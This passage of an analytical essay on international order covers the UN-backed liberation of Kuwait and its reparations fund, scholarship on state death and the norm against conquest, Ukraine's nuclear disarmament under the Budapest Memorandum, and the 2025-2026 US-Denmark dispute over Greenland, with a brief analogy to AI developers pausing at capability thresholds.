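| 678 | 29 November | 12 for, Cuba and Yemen against, China abstaining | Authorised "all necessary means" if Iraq had not withdrawn by 15 January 1991 |

Ethiopia held one of the elected seats and voted for Resolution 678.

The embargo covered oil, which earned Iraq nearly all its foreign income, and Turkey and Saudi Arabia shut the pipelines that carried it. League members had never imposed an oil embargo on Italy. But Iraq was still in Kuwait when the deadline passed. An American-led coalition began bombing on 17 January and launched a ground attack on 24 February. Within four days it had driven the Iraqi army out, and Kuwait's government returned.

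### American power and the Council's authority

A realist can explain the rescue of Kuwait without much reference to the UN, as a decision that the United States made for its own reasons and the Council later approved. Iraq and Kuwait together held roughly a fifth of the world's known oil reserves, and Saudi Arabia, which held more, bordered both. The United States began sending troops to Saudi Arabia, at the Saudis' request, in the first week of August, almost four months before the Council authorised force. Margaret Thatcher, then Britain's prime minister, argued that Kuwait's right to defend itself with the help of others gave enough legal ground for war.

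An institutionalist would answer that the United States could have fought alone but gained a great deal from fighting in a coalition. The Council's resolutions gave other governments a reason to join, made it easier for them to pay, and reassured Moscow that the aim was to free Kuwait. If this is right, the UN's effect should appear in which countries took part and how much they paid, even if Washington would have gone to war anyway.

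More than thirty states sent forces, among them Egypt and Syria, whose presence made it harder for Iraq to present the war as a Western attack on Arabs. But the United States supplied over half a million troops, most of the total, and no combination of the others could have replaced them. Several partners also had reasons to join that were unrelated to the Council. Syria was an old rival of Iraq, and the Arab League had separately voted to send troops to Saudi Arabia. Washington forgave Egypt about $7 billion of military debt and cut aid to Yemen after Yemen voted against Resolution 678. These rewards and penalties came from American power, but Washington used some of them to win votes in the Council, which suggests that it valued those votes.

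The war's funding gives a better idea of how much the UN contributed. The US Defense Department put the extra cost of the war at about $61 billion, and other governments covered about $54 billion of it. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates supplied some $37 billion, but they were paying for their own defence and would surely have done so without a resolution. Japan and Germany supplied roughly $16 billion. Neither would send troops to fight, for constitutional and political reasons, and a UN mandate made it easier for their governments to defend the payments at home. The Council's authority may therefore have saved the United States up to about a quarter of the extra cost, though pressure from Washington also played a part in securing the Japanese and German money.

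The mandate also mattered in the US Senate, which authorised the war by only 52 votes to 47. The measure referred to Resolution 678, and it would have failed if three senators had switched sides. President George H. W. Bush said he could act without Congress, so losing the vote might not have stopped him, but it would have made the war much riskier for him politically.

The Soviet Union accepted more than most observers would have expected a few years earlier. Iraq was a Soviet treaty ally and had bought most of its heavy weapons from Moscow, but the day after the invasion the Soviet foreign minister joined his American counterpart in condemning Iraq. In November Moscow voted for Resolution 678, after obtaining a later deadline than Washington had wanted and a text that avoided the word "force". It sent no troops. In February Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev persuaded Iraq to accept a withdrawal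 plan, but Bush rejected its terms and Moscow did not try to stop the ground war.

Soviet weakness explains much of this. Gorbachev needed Western goodwill and loans, and he was in no position to oppose the United States in the Gulf. But voting in the Council let him approve the war as an equal rather than merely tolerate an attack on Iraq, a Soviet ally. It also gave him agreed terms he could hold Washington to. Bush and his advisers cited the limits of the UN mandate and the fear of a long occupation among their reasons for stopping after the coalition freed Kuwait instead of marching on Baghdad.

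The 2003 war is a rough comparison. The United States fought Iraq again, this time without the Council's authorisation, which France and Russia had made clear they would vote against. Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade from its territory, fewer states contributed, and American taxpayers bore most of the cost. The lack of Council approval cannot explain the whole difference, because the wars differed in other ways, above all in that there was no conquered country to liberate in 2003. Still, the pattern fits both the institutionalist claim about cost and the realist claim that a dominant state can go ahead without permission.

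Kuwait was saved because the United States, the strongest state, wanted to save it. No UN resolution could have saved it without American support. The Security Council made the rescue cheaper, brought more countries into it, and probably helped to limit its aims.

### The compensation fund

The UN's independent contribution is easier to see after the war. In 1991 the Council set up the UN Compensation Commission to assess losses from the invasion and pay for them out of Iraqi oil sales. UN Geneva's *Iraq makes final reparation payment to Kuwait for 1990 invasion* (2022) puts the claims at around 2.7 million, totaling $352.5 billion. The commission upheld about 1.5 million and awarded $52.4 billion, or roughly 15 cents for each dollar claimed.

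The largest award, $14.7 billion, went to Kuwait's state oil company for damage including the burning of its wells, according to The Daily Tribune's *Iraq pays last chunk of $52.4 billion Gulf War reparations*. Iraq paid a share of its oil proceeds that varied over the years and ended at 3 percent. Payments stopped between October 2014 and April 2018 while Iraq was fighting the Islamic State. Kuwait received the last instalment, about $629 million, in January 2022, according to UN Geneva's *United Nations Compensation Commission pays out final compensation award* (2022).

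American military power had forced Iraq to accept the scheme, but an army can't sort 2.7 million claims or keep a debtor paying for three decades. The payments continued long after the Iraqi government that ordered the invasion had fallen. Ethiopia received nothing comparable from the League.

### How often states die

In *The Return of Conquest* (2022), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal defines "state death" as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. By that definition, Ethiopia and Kuwait both suffered temporary state deaths. The definition includes some peaceful mergers as well as conquests. It also includes occupations that leave borders unchanged, which is why Fazal classes some American occupations after the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths.

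Fazal began by revising the standard academic list of states since 1816. *State Death in the International System* (Fazal 2004) used event history analysis, which estimates how a state's traits change its risk of dying over time, and controlled for the state's power and alliances. Buffer states, those lying between two rivals, died significantly more often than others. A state's power was only weakly related to its survival. Her explanation for the danger to buffer states resembles the prisoners' dilemma. Each rival fears that the other will take the country in between, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone.

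From 1816 to 1945, a state disappeared every three years on average, about 43 in all. The world had about a third as many states then as now, so the same risk per state would eliminate roughly one a year today. About a quarter of all states in that period ended violently. By a different count, in Fazal's book *State Death*, half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist.

Diplomatic recognition seems to have offered some protection. African and Asian countries that hosted no consulates or embassies from the colonial powers were more likely to disappear, even if they had signed commercial treaties with those powers. Britain made treaties with Indian states such as Punjab but never opened diplomatic missions there, and in Fazal's view such a slight often preceded invasion. Recognition was clearly not enough to save Ethiopia, which had diplomatic relations with the main powers and a seat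 in the League.

Violent state death almost ceased after 1945, though Fazal lists exceptions, including North Vietnam's takeover of South Vietnam in 1975. She also finds that about half the states that died violently since 1816 later came back, and that nationalist resistance to the occupier is an important predictor of their return.

### Why conquest became rare

Fazal's main explanation is a norm against conquest, a shared standard that states should not take each other's territory by force. Woodrow Wilson promoted it after the First World War, the League's members wrote a version into Article 10, and in 1945 UN members promised in the Charter not to use force against any state's territory. In Fazal's view, a norm survives only if others punish those who break it, and the coalition that freed Kuwait also strengthened the norm.

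But Fazal's *State Death* credits the United States with spreading and enforcing the norm against conquest, and warns that conquest could return if American power or preferences changed. Vanderbilt Law School's *The Prohibition of Annexations is Foundational to the World Order* similarly attributes the ban's survival to American security commitments. However, Schultz's *Holding the World Together* (2025) notes that the United States sometimes tolerated seizures of territory by its partners, such as Israel's in 1967 and Turkey's in 1974.

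Nuclear weapons, which arrived in the same year as the UN Charter, made war between great powers far more dangerous, and Fazal accepts that they gave those powers a reason to avoid it. But deterrence cannot easily explain restraint between states that had no nuclear weapons. When Vietnam invaded Cambodia in 1978, for example, it installed a government of its choice but claimed no territory beyond a few disputed islands. A norm against taking land fits that behaviour better, although Vietnam may also have found it easier to work through a friendly government than to run a province. A norm that protects a weak state's borders may do much less to protect its right to choose its own rulers.

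Growing trade also reduced the rewards of conquest, because countries could buy resources they once had to seize. American dominance, the UN, nuclear weapons and freer trade all spread in the decades after 1945, so comparing the years before and after that date cannot show which mattered most.

Altman (2020), in *Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, argues that the change in conquest is largely a symptom of the decline of war and that the evidence for a norm against conquest is weak. His later book, summarised in the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), documents many seizures since 1945. Attempts to take large areas have become rarer, but states have continued to seize small ones. These small seizures are a serious problem for a strong version of the norm, which should protect an island as much as a capital. They fit the view that states weigh the consequences of conquest, since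 an aggressor can hope to take an island without starting a major war.

Douglas Lemke tested the norm on the developing world. In *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), a chapter of his book *How States Die*, he included "territorial contenders", groups that control land without international recognition, such as Somaliland. The contenders were less likely to die after 1945, but he could not reproduce the finding for recognised states once he left out the developed world. This is the reverse of what one would expect if norms protect recognised states. Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, reviewing the book, still thinks its results as a whole fit the idea of a rule-based international society better than they fit realism. He also points out that Lemke counts a state as dead when a contender replaces its government, so Lemke's totals include the outcomes of some civil wars, which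 a norm against conquest by other states was never meant to prevent.

Schultz suggests that most borders might hold even if the norm and American support both weakened, because governments, businesses and local people organise their affairs around a settled border, and reopening it would harm both sides. New territorial disputes become very rare after two decades without one. No settled border in Latin America came back into dispute during the Second World War, and African governments agreed to keep their colonial borders largely because each feared what would follow if any border moved.

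Schultz estimates that 80 percent of neighbouring pairs of states in 2025 had either never had a territorial dispute or had settled their last one at least twenty years earlier. Twenty-four pairs, about 7 percent, had an active dispute in which at least one side had threatened or used force in the previous twenty years. Fazal is more worried in *Conquest Is Back* (RealClearWorld, 2025), an excerpt from a later essay. She argues that if Russia keeps Ukrainian land, and especially if other governments recognise the transfer, more states may be tempted to try conquest.

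## Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukraine could appeal to a written promise as well as the general ban on conquest. In Budapest in 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States had promised to respect Ukraine's borders as part of a deal in which Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons that the Soviet Union had left on its soil. The promise about borders plainly failed. But when Ukrainians say, as they often do, that their country gave away the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal for nothing, they overstate its control over the weapons and understate what it received.

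### Weapons that Ukraine held but could not fire

When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, Ukraine had 176 intercontinental missiles carrying 1,240 warheads, 44 long-range bombers with 1,068 nuclear cruise missiles, and 2,883 tactical nuclear weapons on its territory (Sinovets and Budjeryn, *Interpreting the Bomb*, 2017). Tactical weapons have shorter ranges and are meant for the battlefield.

In July 1990, while Ukraine was still a Soviet republic, its parliament declared that the country intended to become neutral and free of nuclear weapons. The Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986 had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear. The declaration's drafters also doubted that Ukraine could become independent while Moscow ran a nuclear force on its territory.

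In December 1991 the former Soviet republics put the strategic nuclear weapons under a joint command. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, and the joint commander, Marshal Shaposhnikov, held the authority to launch, but they were supposed to get the agreement of the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan first, over a special telephone line. Yeltsin allegedly signed a secret decree that let him skip the call in an emergency. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, asked his specialists for a "blocking button" to stop a launch, but they could not make one. According to Mariana Budjeryn's *Inheriting the Bomb*, Kravchuk's veto depended on whether one general would consult him after receiving a launch order from Moscow.

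It is less clear who had physical custody of the warheads. Ukrainian officials told the Americans in 1993 that only Ukrainian personnel ran the storage sites, and retired Russian officers later told the same to Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who took part in the negotiations. Budjeryn suggests that a Russian directorate controlled the sites. In his review of her book, Pifer says he doesn't know how to reconcile the accounts (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025, *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal*). If only Ukrainian personnel ran the sites, Ukraine could have obstructed the removal of the warheads even though it could not launch them.

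### What Ukraine received

The tactical weapons had all gone to Russia by May 1992, but Ukraine wanted compensation for the strategic ones. It claimed to be as much an heir to the Soviet Union as Russia was, and therefore to own the weapons on its territory. This claim conflicted with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, and the United States insisted that the Soviet collapse should not create any more.

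Ukraine, Russia and the United States settled most of the terms in January 1994. Ukraine would send the warheads to Russia, and Russia would compensate Ukraine for the uranium in them with fuel for Ukrainian power stations. The United States would pay to dismantle the missiles, silos and bombers. In the first ten months, Ukraine was to ship at least 200 warheads while Russia supplied fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, so each side could stop if the other did. The last warheads left Ukraine by June 1996.

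Security could not arrive in instalments. In an interview, Arms Control Today's *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (2022), Budjeryn recalls that Ukraine's negotiators wanted a binding treaty or some stated penalty for a breach. They knew that they had obtained neither when the four governments signed the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994) on 5 December. In it, Russia, Britain and the United States made five commitments to Ukraine, and all four signatories made a sixth:

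1. They would respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders. They had accepted this principle in the Helsinki Final Act, a 1975 declaration on European security.
2. They would not threaten or use force against Ukraine's territory or political independence, and would never use their weapons against it except in self-defence or otherwise in line with the UN Charter. The Charter already bound them to this.
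3. They would not use economic coercion to make Ukraine serve their interests, another Helsinki principle.
4. They would seek immediate Security Council action to help Ukraine if it became the victim of aggression, or of a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used".
5. They would not use nuclear weapons against Ukraine unless it attacked them or their allies in association with a nuclear-armed state. They had given similar pledges to other non-nuclear members of the NPT.
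6. All four would consult if a question arose about these commitments.

Budjeryn considers only the last of these new.

### Assurance and guarantee

An assurance of this kind limits what the state giving it may do, whereas a guarantee like NATO's commits that state to help when someone else attacks. Britain and the United States could keep every promise in the memorandum while Russia occupied all of Ukraine with conventional forces, as long as they attended any consultations. Even the fourth commitment would only have required them to go to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

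The memorandum's English title uses "assurances", but the Russian and Ukrainian titles use words that normally translate as "guarantees", and all three texts are equally valid. Blinken OSA Archivum's *Nuclear Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum* reproduces a Hungarian newspaper report from the time that described the promises as security guarantees. The dispute over the title matters less than it seems, because no clause in any of the three languages commits a signatory to defend Ukraine.

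Whether the memorandum was legally binding is also open to argument. It took effect on signature, and Ukraine registered it with the UN in October 2014, as states do with treaties. Budjeryn, however, considers it non-binding. The UN Charter already prohibited Russia from invading, so a clearly binding memorandum would not by itself have added a penalty.

### The case for keeping the weapons

Mearsheimer (1993), a prominent realist, had warned against the exchange in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*. He argued that Russia might one day try to reconquer Ukraine, that Ukraine's army would eventually lose to a country about three times as powerful, and that no Western state would offer a meaningful guarantee. He concluded that nuclear weapons were the only reliable deterrent.

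He tested the idea on a hypothetical surprise attack that destroyed all of Ukraine's bombers and 90 percent of its missiles. Eighteen missiles with 128 warheads would survive. If only a tenth of the warheads got through, 13 would still hit Russian cities, and he thought no Russian leader would accept that risk.

The calculation assumes that Ukraine could have fired the surviving missiles. Mearsheimer called control of them "murky" and noted that Kyiv was developing its own command system. Budjeryn thinks that Ukraine could technically have taken control with some effort, but she doubts that the missiles would have been much use against Russia. Their range was 10,000 kilometres or more, so they could credibly threaten only distant places such as Vladivostok. The bombers' cruise missiles were not limited to distant targets, and Mearsheimer saw signs that Ukraine might control the bombers. But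 he expected Ukraine to lose the bombers first in a surprise attack.

Ukraine also lacked the facilities to make and replace warheads. An article in War on the Rocks argues that it had enough scientists and military industry to fill the gaps if it had chosen to. The attempt would have come during a severe economic contraction. According to Pifer, it would also have risked partnerships with the United States and NATO, large aid programmes, and Western support for cheap loans from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Russia might also have attacked before the weapons were ready. Mearsheimer expected Moscow to consider attacking, but to be deterred by even a small chance of nuclear retaliation.

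He was right about the danger from Russia and the West's reluctance to give a guarantee, but wrong that Ukraine would keep its weapons whatever other states did. Sinovets and Budjeryn found little interest among Ukrainian leaders in using them to deter anyone, and Pifer writes that Budjeryn found no widespread fear of a major war with Russia in Kyiv in the early 1990s. A working deterrent might have prevented the invasion, but Ukraine did not have one to give up. It had the materials for one and, more usefully, could delay a transfer that Washington and Moscow badly wanted. It is harder to judge whether Ukraine could have used that power to get a firmer promise, and Budjeryn does not claim to know.

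### The consultations and the UN votes

As Russian troops took over Crimea, Ukraine asked for the consultations promised in the memorandum. On 5 March 2014 the American and British foreign ministers met Ukraine's in Paris. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, was also in Paris but did not attend. Budjeryn told Connecticut Public (2022) that Russia claimed it had signed the memorandum with a different government from the "illegitimate" one then in Kyiv. She rejects this argument because states, not governments, are the parties to international agreements.

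Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, called for consultations again on 19 February 2022. He warned that if they failed, Ukraine would have every right to doubt the whole 1994 bargain. Russia launched its full-scale invasion five days later.

Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution condemning it, so Ukraine's supporters turned to the General Assembly, where every member has one vote and none has a veto.

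| Date | Body | Proposal | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2014 | Security Council | Declare Crimea's referendum on joining Russia invalid | 13 for, China abstaining, Russia's veto |
| 27 March 2014 | General Assembly | Affirm Ukraine's borders | 100 for, 11 against, 58 abstaining |
| 25 February 2022 | Security Council | Condemn the invasion and demand withdrawal | 11 for, 3 abstaining, Russia's veto |
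| 2 March 2022 | General Assembly | The same demand | 141 for, 5 against, 35 abstaining |
| 12 October 2022 | General Assembly | Reject Russia's annexation of four more regions | 143 for, 5 against, 35 abstaining |
| 24 February 2025 | General Assembly | Repeat the demand for withdrawal | 93 for, 18 against, 65 abstaining |

The General Assembly can recommend measures but cannot order sanctions or authorise a war, as the Security Council did for Kuwait. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, ordered Russia in March 2022 to suspend its military operations, but Russia continued them. In its 2022 votes, the Assembly clearly identified Russia as the aggressor, which probably made it harder for other governments to recognise the annexations. Support for these resolutions had shrunk by 2025, when the United States joined Russia in voting against one.

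Ukraine's own army kept it fighting, with weapons and money supplied outside the UN. Governments acted singly or through the European Union (EU) and NATO, although Ukraine belonged to neither. About forty states imposed sanctions on Russia, far fewer than had condemned the invasion. By December 2026 the NATO allies had provided about €67 billion of the €70 billion in aid they had pledged for the year, according to UNN's *Security Guarantees for Ukraine* (2026). UNIAN's *Україна отримає юридично зобов’язуючі гарантії безпеки після припинення вогню* reports that the EU has promised €90 billion by the end of 2027. Ukraine's European partners also intend to keep Russian assets frozen until Russia ends its aggression and pays for the damage. Kuwait could rely on a compensation fund that the Security Council had imposed on Iraq, but Russia's veto rules out a similar fund for Ukraine.

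The memorandum did not oblige the United States and Britain to give any of this aid, and Budjeryn criticises them for hardly mentioning the document when they did. She thinks that linking the aid to the memorandum would have shown other states that a country which disarms will not be abandoned. The damage to confidence in disarmament appeared quickly in Ukraine, where 49.3 percent of people wanted their country to become a nuclear power again by the second half of 2014, up from a previous high of 33 percent in 1994.

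### The guarantees on offer in December 2026

Ukraine is now negotiating over the kind of promise it failed to get in 1994. At a meeting in Berlin on 19 November 2026, the American envoy Jared Kushner said President Trump was ready to consider an arrangement modelled on Article 5, NATO's collective defence clause. But American negotiators have privately ruled out troops or bases in Ukraine, according to the Kyiv Independent's *US rules out troops, military bases in Ukraine under post-war security guarantees* (2026). Zelensky said he had seen nothing in writing about who would respond to a new attack or how.

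The European offer is more detailed. UNITED24 Media's *European Leaders Back Multinational Force and Binding Security Guarantees for Ukraine* reports that Germany, France and Britain have backed legally binding commitments to respond to another attack, and a multinational force after a ceasefire. Russia calls foreign troops in Ukraine a "legitimate target", and in early December it was still refusing a ceasefire as the first step. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, has said that any guarantee must be acceptable to Russia, which would give the most likely attacker a say in how well Ukraine is protected.

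Euronews' *Zelenskyy discusses 'concrete' security guarantees with NATO commander* (2026) reports that Zelensky discussed the options with NATO's commander in Europe at the end of November and described them as more concrete. Two days later, NATO's secretary general confirmed that the United States would take part but did not specify what it would do. According to h.ua's *Європейські союзники НАТО вимагають конкретизувати гарантії безпеки для України* (2026), Ukraine's ambassador to NATO wants a binding treaty with set procedures for responding to an attack, shared military plans and an integrated command, equipment and units already in Ukraine, and regular exercises. The same article reports that six NATO diplomats fear a vague guarantee could weaken trust in Article 5 itself if Russia attacked again and the allies did little.

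Most of what the ambassador asks for would have to be in place before an attack. Stationing foreign units in Ukraine would make it harder for their governments to stay out of a new war, whereas a written promise lets them wait until war comes to decide whether to join.

### Giving up a capability first

A party that disarms first loses the means to punish the other side for breaking its word. The fuel deal avoided this problem because Ukraine could have stopped shipping warheads if the fuel had not come. The promise to respect Ukraine's borders had no end date, so Ukraine still had to rely on it long after sending away its last warhead.

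American negotiators have asked whether Ukraine would withdraw from Donbas, its eastern industrial region, in exchange for NATO membership. Ukraine's army could leave within weeks, but membership needs the consent of all 32 allies, who disagree about admitting Ukraine. If Ukraine withdrew first, it would again have given up something it could not easily recover in return for a promise others might not keep. Joining before withdrawing would protect Ukraine better, but Russia rejects its membership either way.

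Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up Soviet nuclear weapons and received nearly identical memoranda, and Russia has invaded neither, so disarming does not make an attack inevitable. The different outcomes suggest that Russia's aims towards each country mattered more than the memoranda's wording.

A state or developer asked to stop at an AI capability threshold would face a similar risk. It would give up progress immediately, then rely for years on its rivals to keep their promises to stop too or to share the benefits. One difference is that Ukraine could not get back the warheads it sent to Russia, whereas a developer that pauses keeps its staff, chips and trained models. It can threaten to resume if a rival cheats, as long as it finds out before the rival is too far ahead. But a developer may also be giving up more than Ukraine did because, unlike Ukraine, it already controls its systems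 and could use them the next day.

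## Greenland, Denmark and pressure from NATO's strongest member

Denmark helped found NATO in 1949, and the other members have promised to help it if anyone attacks, which is the kind of promise Ukraine is still asking for. But in 2025 the threat came from the United States, which supplies most of the alliance's military strength. President Trump wanted Greenland, a self-governing territory of about 57,000 people within the Kingdom of Denmark, and for about a year he refused to rule out taking it by force. In September 2026 the United States, Denmark and Greenland signed an agreement that left Greenland Danish and gave the United States wider military rights there.

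### From the first demands to Davos

In 1941, with Denmark under German occupation, its envoy in Washington let American forces defend Greenland. Denmark wanted them to leave after the war, but they stayed, and in 1946 the US government offered to buy the island for $100 million. Denmark declined. In 1951, after both countries had joined NATO, they replaced the wartime arrangement with a defence agreement that allowed American bases in agreed "defence areas" for as long as the North Atlantic Treaty lasts. A 2004 amendment, signed at Igaliku, required the United States to consult and inform Denmark and Greenland before making significant changes to its operations.

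Mikkel Runge Olesen, a Danish researcher quoted by Fortune (2026), calls the 1951 agreement "very generous". Trump's threats baffled Danish officials because the United States could have expanded its presence in Greenland by asking.

In January 2025, shortly before taking office, Trump declined to rule out military or economic pressure to acquire Greenland. In March he told Congress that the United States would get it "one way or the other". Denmark first responded by spending more on defence. In an agreement published by Greenland's government (Naalakkersuisut, 2025), Danish parties set out the first steps to strengthen Arctic defences and promised a second package.

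The dispute became a crisis in January 2026, days after American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The White House said using the military was "always an option". Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, warned that an American attack on a NATO country would end the alliance. On 14 January the Danish and Greenlandic foreign ministers met Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio in Washington. They agreed only to set up a working group. Fortune (2026) reported that Denmark had already said the United States could enlarge its military presence.

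That week several allies sent soldiers to Greenland. On 17 January Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs from 1 February unless Denmark gave up the island. Four days later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he ruled out using force. He then met NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, withdrew the tariff threat and announced a "framework" without giving details, according to AFP's *What we know about Trump's Greenland 'framework' deal* (2026). Frederiksen said Danish sovereignty was not up for discussion, and officials began renegotiating the 1951 agreement.

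### A treaty without a procedure against a member

Article 1 of the North Atlantic Treaty requires members to settle their disputes peacefully and not to threaten or use force in ways inconsistent with the purposes of the UN. An American threat to seize Greenland is hard to reconcile with that commitment, but the treaty gives no court or committee the power to rule on a breach.

Article 4 commits members to consult whenever any of them thinks a member's territory, political independence or security is under threat. It doesn't require the threat to come from outside the alliance, so Denmark could have called a meeting. But the United States would have taken part, and NATO's governing council decides by consensus, so a single member can block any joint statement or action against itself. Denmark did not formally invoke Article 4 during the January crisis.

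Under Article 5, members treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all. Each must then help by taking "such action as it deems necessary", which may include armed force. Article 6 extends this protection to members' islands in the North Atlantic, including Greenland. Neither article makes an exception for an attack by another member, an omission Senator Taft had complained about.

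In practice, each ally would have had to decide for itself whether to resist the United States. NATO could not have organised a joint defence without American consent, and an American general commands its forces in Europe. The treaty also has no clause for suspending or expelling a member. The League of Nations was better equipped for this problem on paper, since it could expel a member that broke its rules.

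The European Union has a separate mutual-assistance clause, Article 42(7) of the EU treaty, which obliges members to aid another member that suffers armed aggression on its territory. The United States has no veto over it. Greenland left the European Community in 1985, so it is debatable whether the clause covers the island. Most EU members also depend on the United States for much of their own defence.

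Iceland pressured a stronger NATO member in 1976. During a dispute over fishing rights, it broke off diplomatic relations with Britain and threatened to close the American base at Keflavik. Britain soon accepted most of Iceland's terms. Iceland had no army, but it controlled a base that Britain's most important ally wanted to keep. Denmark could not use the same tactic because the United States was its opponent, and expelling the Americans from Greenland might have given them a pretext to take the island.

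### What Denmark used instead

Germany initially sent 13 soldiers to Greenland, France about 15 and Britain a single officer, alongside a larger Danish contingent. The deployments were too small to stop an American landing. Their value was political, because a landing would have required Trump to order American troops to confront soldiers from several allied countries.

Trump threatened tariffs on the countries that had joined the deployment, so their solidarity initially brought more pressure. He dropped the threat of force within a week of the troops' arrival, but he had other reasons to do so, and it is doubtful that he ever intended to invade. The deployments probably made force slightly less attractive.

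The EU had more leverage. Its 27 members share one trade policy, so tariffs on Denmark or Germany become a dispute with all of them. EU-American trade in goods and services was worth about €1.7 trillion in 2024. Under a 2025 trade deal, the EU had suspended retaliatory tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, but the suspension was due to end in early February 2026. On 21 January the European Parliament stopped work on approving tariff cuts promised in that deal.

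French President Emmanuel Macron wanted to go further and use the EU's anti-coercion instrument, a law in force since December 2023. It applies when a foreign government restricts or threatens to restrict trade or investment to make the EU or a member state change its policy. Tariffs meant to force Denmark to give up territory fit that definition closely.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has up to four months to examine a case of suspected coercion. National governments then normally have eight weeks to decide by qualified majority whether coercion exists. A finding of coercion needs the support of at least 55 percent of the members, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population, so one government sympathetic to the accused country cannot block it. The Commission then tries to negotiate a settlement. If the talks fail, it can propose tariffs, limits on services and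 investment, or exclusion from public contracts.

The EU had never used the anti-coercion instrument and did not use it over Greenland. The full procedure could easily have taken longer than Trump's two-week deadline, whereas the EU could have imposed its suspended tariffs almost at once. In January the instrument mattered mainly as a sign of how far the dispute might go.

European trade power probably does not fully explain why Trump backed down. In July 2025 the EU had the same €93 billion list and the same law, yet it accepted American tariffs of 15 percent on most of its exports. Its threats may have been more believable in 2026 because the dispute concerned a member's territory. Investors also reacted much more sharply in 2026. American shares fell by about 2 percent on 20 January, in their worst day in months, and Trump backed down the next day. The timing suggests that the prospect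 of a trade war mattered, but we cannot tell from it how much European threats and falling markets each contributed.

In a January 2025 poll for the newspapers Sermitsiaq and Berlingske, 85 percent of Greenlanders opposed leaving Denmark to join the United States, and 6 percent were in favour. Chatham House's *If Trump's 'framework' Greenland agreement relies on creating 'sovereign' bases* (2026) explains that a state cannot legally transfer a large territory against the will of the people living there. Denmark therefore could not lawfully have sold Greenland over the islanders' objections, even if it had wanted to. Their opposition could not have stopped an invasion, but it gave Trump no basis for claiming to act on their behalf.

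Most American voters also opposed Trump's effort to acquire Greenland. In a Quinnipiac University poll in January 2026, 86 percent opposed taking it by force and 55 percent opposed buying it. Senators from both parties introduced a bill to deny funding for seizing an ally's territory. Domestic opposition was a serious obstacle to buying the island, because Congress would have had to fund the purchase, and it made an invasion politically risky. It did less to restrain tariffs, which Trump had been imposing without new votes in Congress.

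No public record shows how Trump weighed these pressures. The most likely explanation is that markets and the prospect of European retaliation led him to drop the tariffs, while opposition at home and the likely damage to NATO made force unattractive. Rutte may have helped by allowing Trump to present his retreat as a deal with NATO, much as Britain and France could present their withdrawal from Suez as a handover to a UN force.

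### What the September agreement changed

During the talks, Washington wanted to remove every limit on its military presence, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks Carte Blanche for Military Presence in Greenland* (2026). Negotiators had reportedly also considered giving the United States sovereignty over small base areas, as Britain has in Cyprus. Trump, Frederiksen and Greenland's prime minister, Jens-Frederik Nielsen, signed the agreement in New York on 22 September. It transfers no territory but considerably widens American rights.

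| Subject | 1951 agreement, amended in 2004 | 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Existing base | The United States operates Pituffik, in the northwest | It may modernise and expand Pituffik |
| New bases | Denmark must agree | The United States may open bases at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig, with details by mutual agreement, and may add others |
| Movement | Free movement between defence areas, with some rights to overfly and land | Overflight, landing and undersea rights across Greenland and its waters |
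| Foreign investment | No restrictions | Limits on investors from outside NATO, its partners and the EU in sensitive sectors |
| Duration | The life of the North Atlantic Treaty | No end date, and it continues if Greenland becomes independent |

The United States, Greenland and Denmark can amend their security agreement only by mutual consent, and an independent Greenland would have to stay in NATO, according to The Korea Times' *What is in the US-Greenland-Denmark security deal?* (2026). States outside the alliance may not keep forces or installations on the island unless all three agree. The agreement sets no troop numbers and does not cover American claims to Greenland's minerals.

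The most important ambiguity is whether the United States needs Denmark's consent for further bases. Under Article IV of the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' official text, *Agreement between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark*, the United States "may establish additional defense areas". A joint committee then decides "implementation details based on mutual agreement". If it cannot agree within 90 days, the matter goes to deputy ministers and then to ministers. The clause provides no further step if the ministers disagree. Denmark can argue that no base can go ahead without its consent, but Washington can answer that Denmark has already accepted further bases in principle and may negotiate only the details.

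Trump said the deal gave the United States "permanent control over security" and that no adversary could make sensitive investments without written American approval (Krishnan, 2026, *U.S. Secures 'Permanent Control' of Greenland Security in New Arctic Deal*). This is exaggerated but not baseless. According to Mondaq's *The Greenland Deal*, Greenland will screen investments under its own law, in cooperation with Denmark and after consulting American authorities. But a restricted investor can get an exemption only if all three governments agree that there is no threat, so the United States can block one.

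The three governments recognised Danish sovereignty and Greenlanders' right to self-determination in the preamble. Preambles guide the interpretation of a treaty but seldom create separate obligations. The United States had already recognised Danish sovereignty in the 1951 agreement, and that did not prevent the crisis.

Greenland's parliament approved the deal on 3 November by 16 votes to none, with seven abstentions, according to Sweden Herald's *Greenland's Parliament Approves US Defence Agreement, Denmark to Vote on November 19* (2026). The abstentions came from Naleraq, an opposition party that wants faster independence and had been the most pro-American in parliament. It called the terms bad for Greenlanders and had asked for a referendum. Denmark's parliament approved the deal on 19 November by 109 votes to none, according to ABC News' *Danish lawmakers approve a security deal with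 Greenland and the US* (2026). The agreement takes effect once Denmark formally notifies Washington, and it does not need a vote in Congress.

### Did membership make a difference?

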